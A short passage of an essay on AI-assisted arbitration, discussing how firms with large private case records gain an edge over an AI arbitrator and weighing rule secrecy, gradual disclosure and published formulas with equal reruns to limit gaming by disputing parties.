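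In arbitration, large law firms and companies that often have disputes would probably have the advantage. According to National Law Review, the American Arbitration Association trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards. Such awards are generally confidential, as Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes, so a small builder can't collect a similar set. A firm with hundreds of past cases can learn from its own private records and pay for practice runs.

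*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a compromise between secrecy and full publication, in which information about a rule is released gradually so that qualified people can pass but unqualified people don't learn enough to game it. This makes sense for loans, where some applicants will repay and others won't. It is harder to apply to A and B, since both have a legitimate claim and either could exaggerate it.

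If the arbiter uses a formula, it would be better to publish the rule and give both companies the same number of reruns after they lock their inputs. A's award will still reveal the walk-away value B stated. If B can't accept that, the companies need a rule that doesn't use that value, such as a fixed division.
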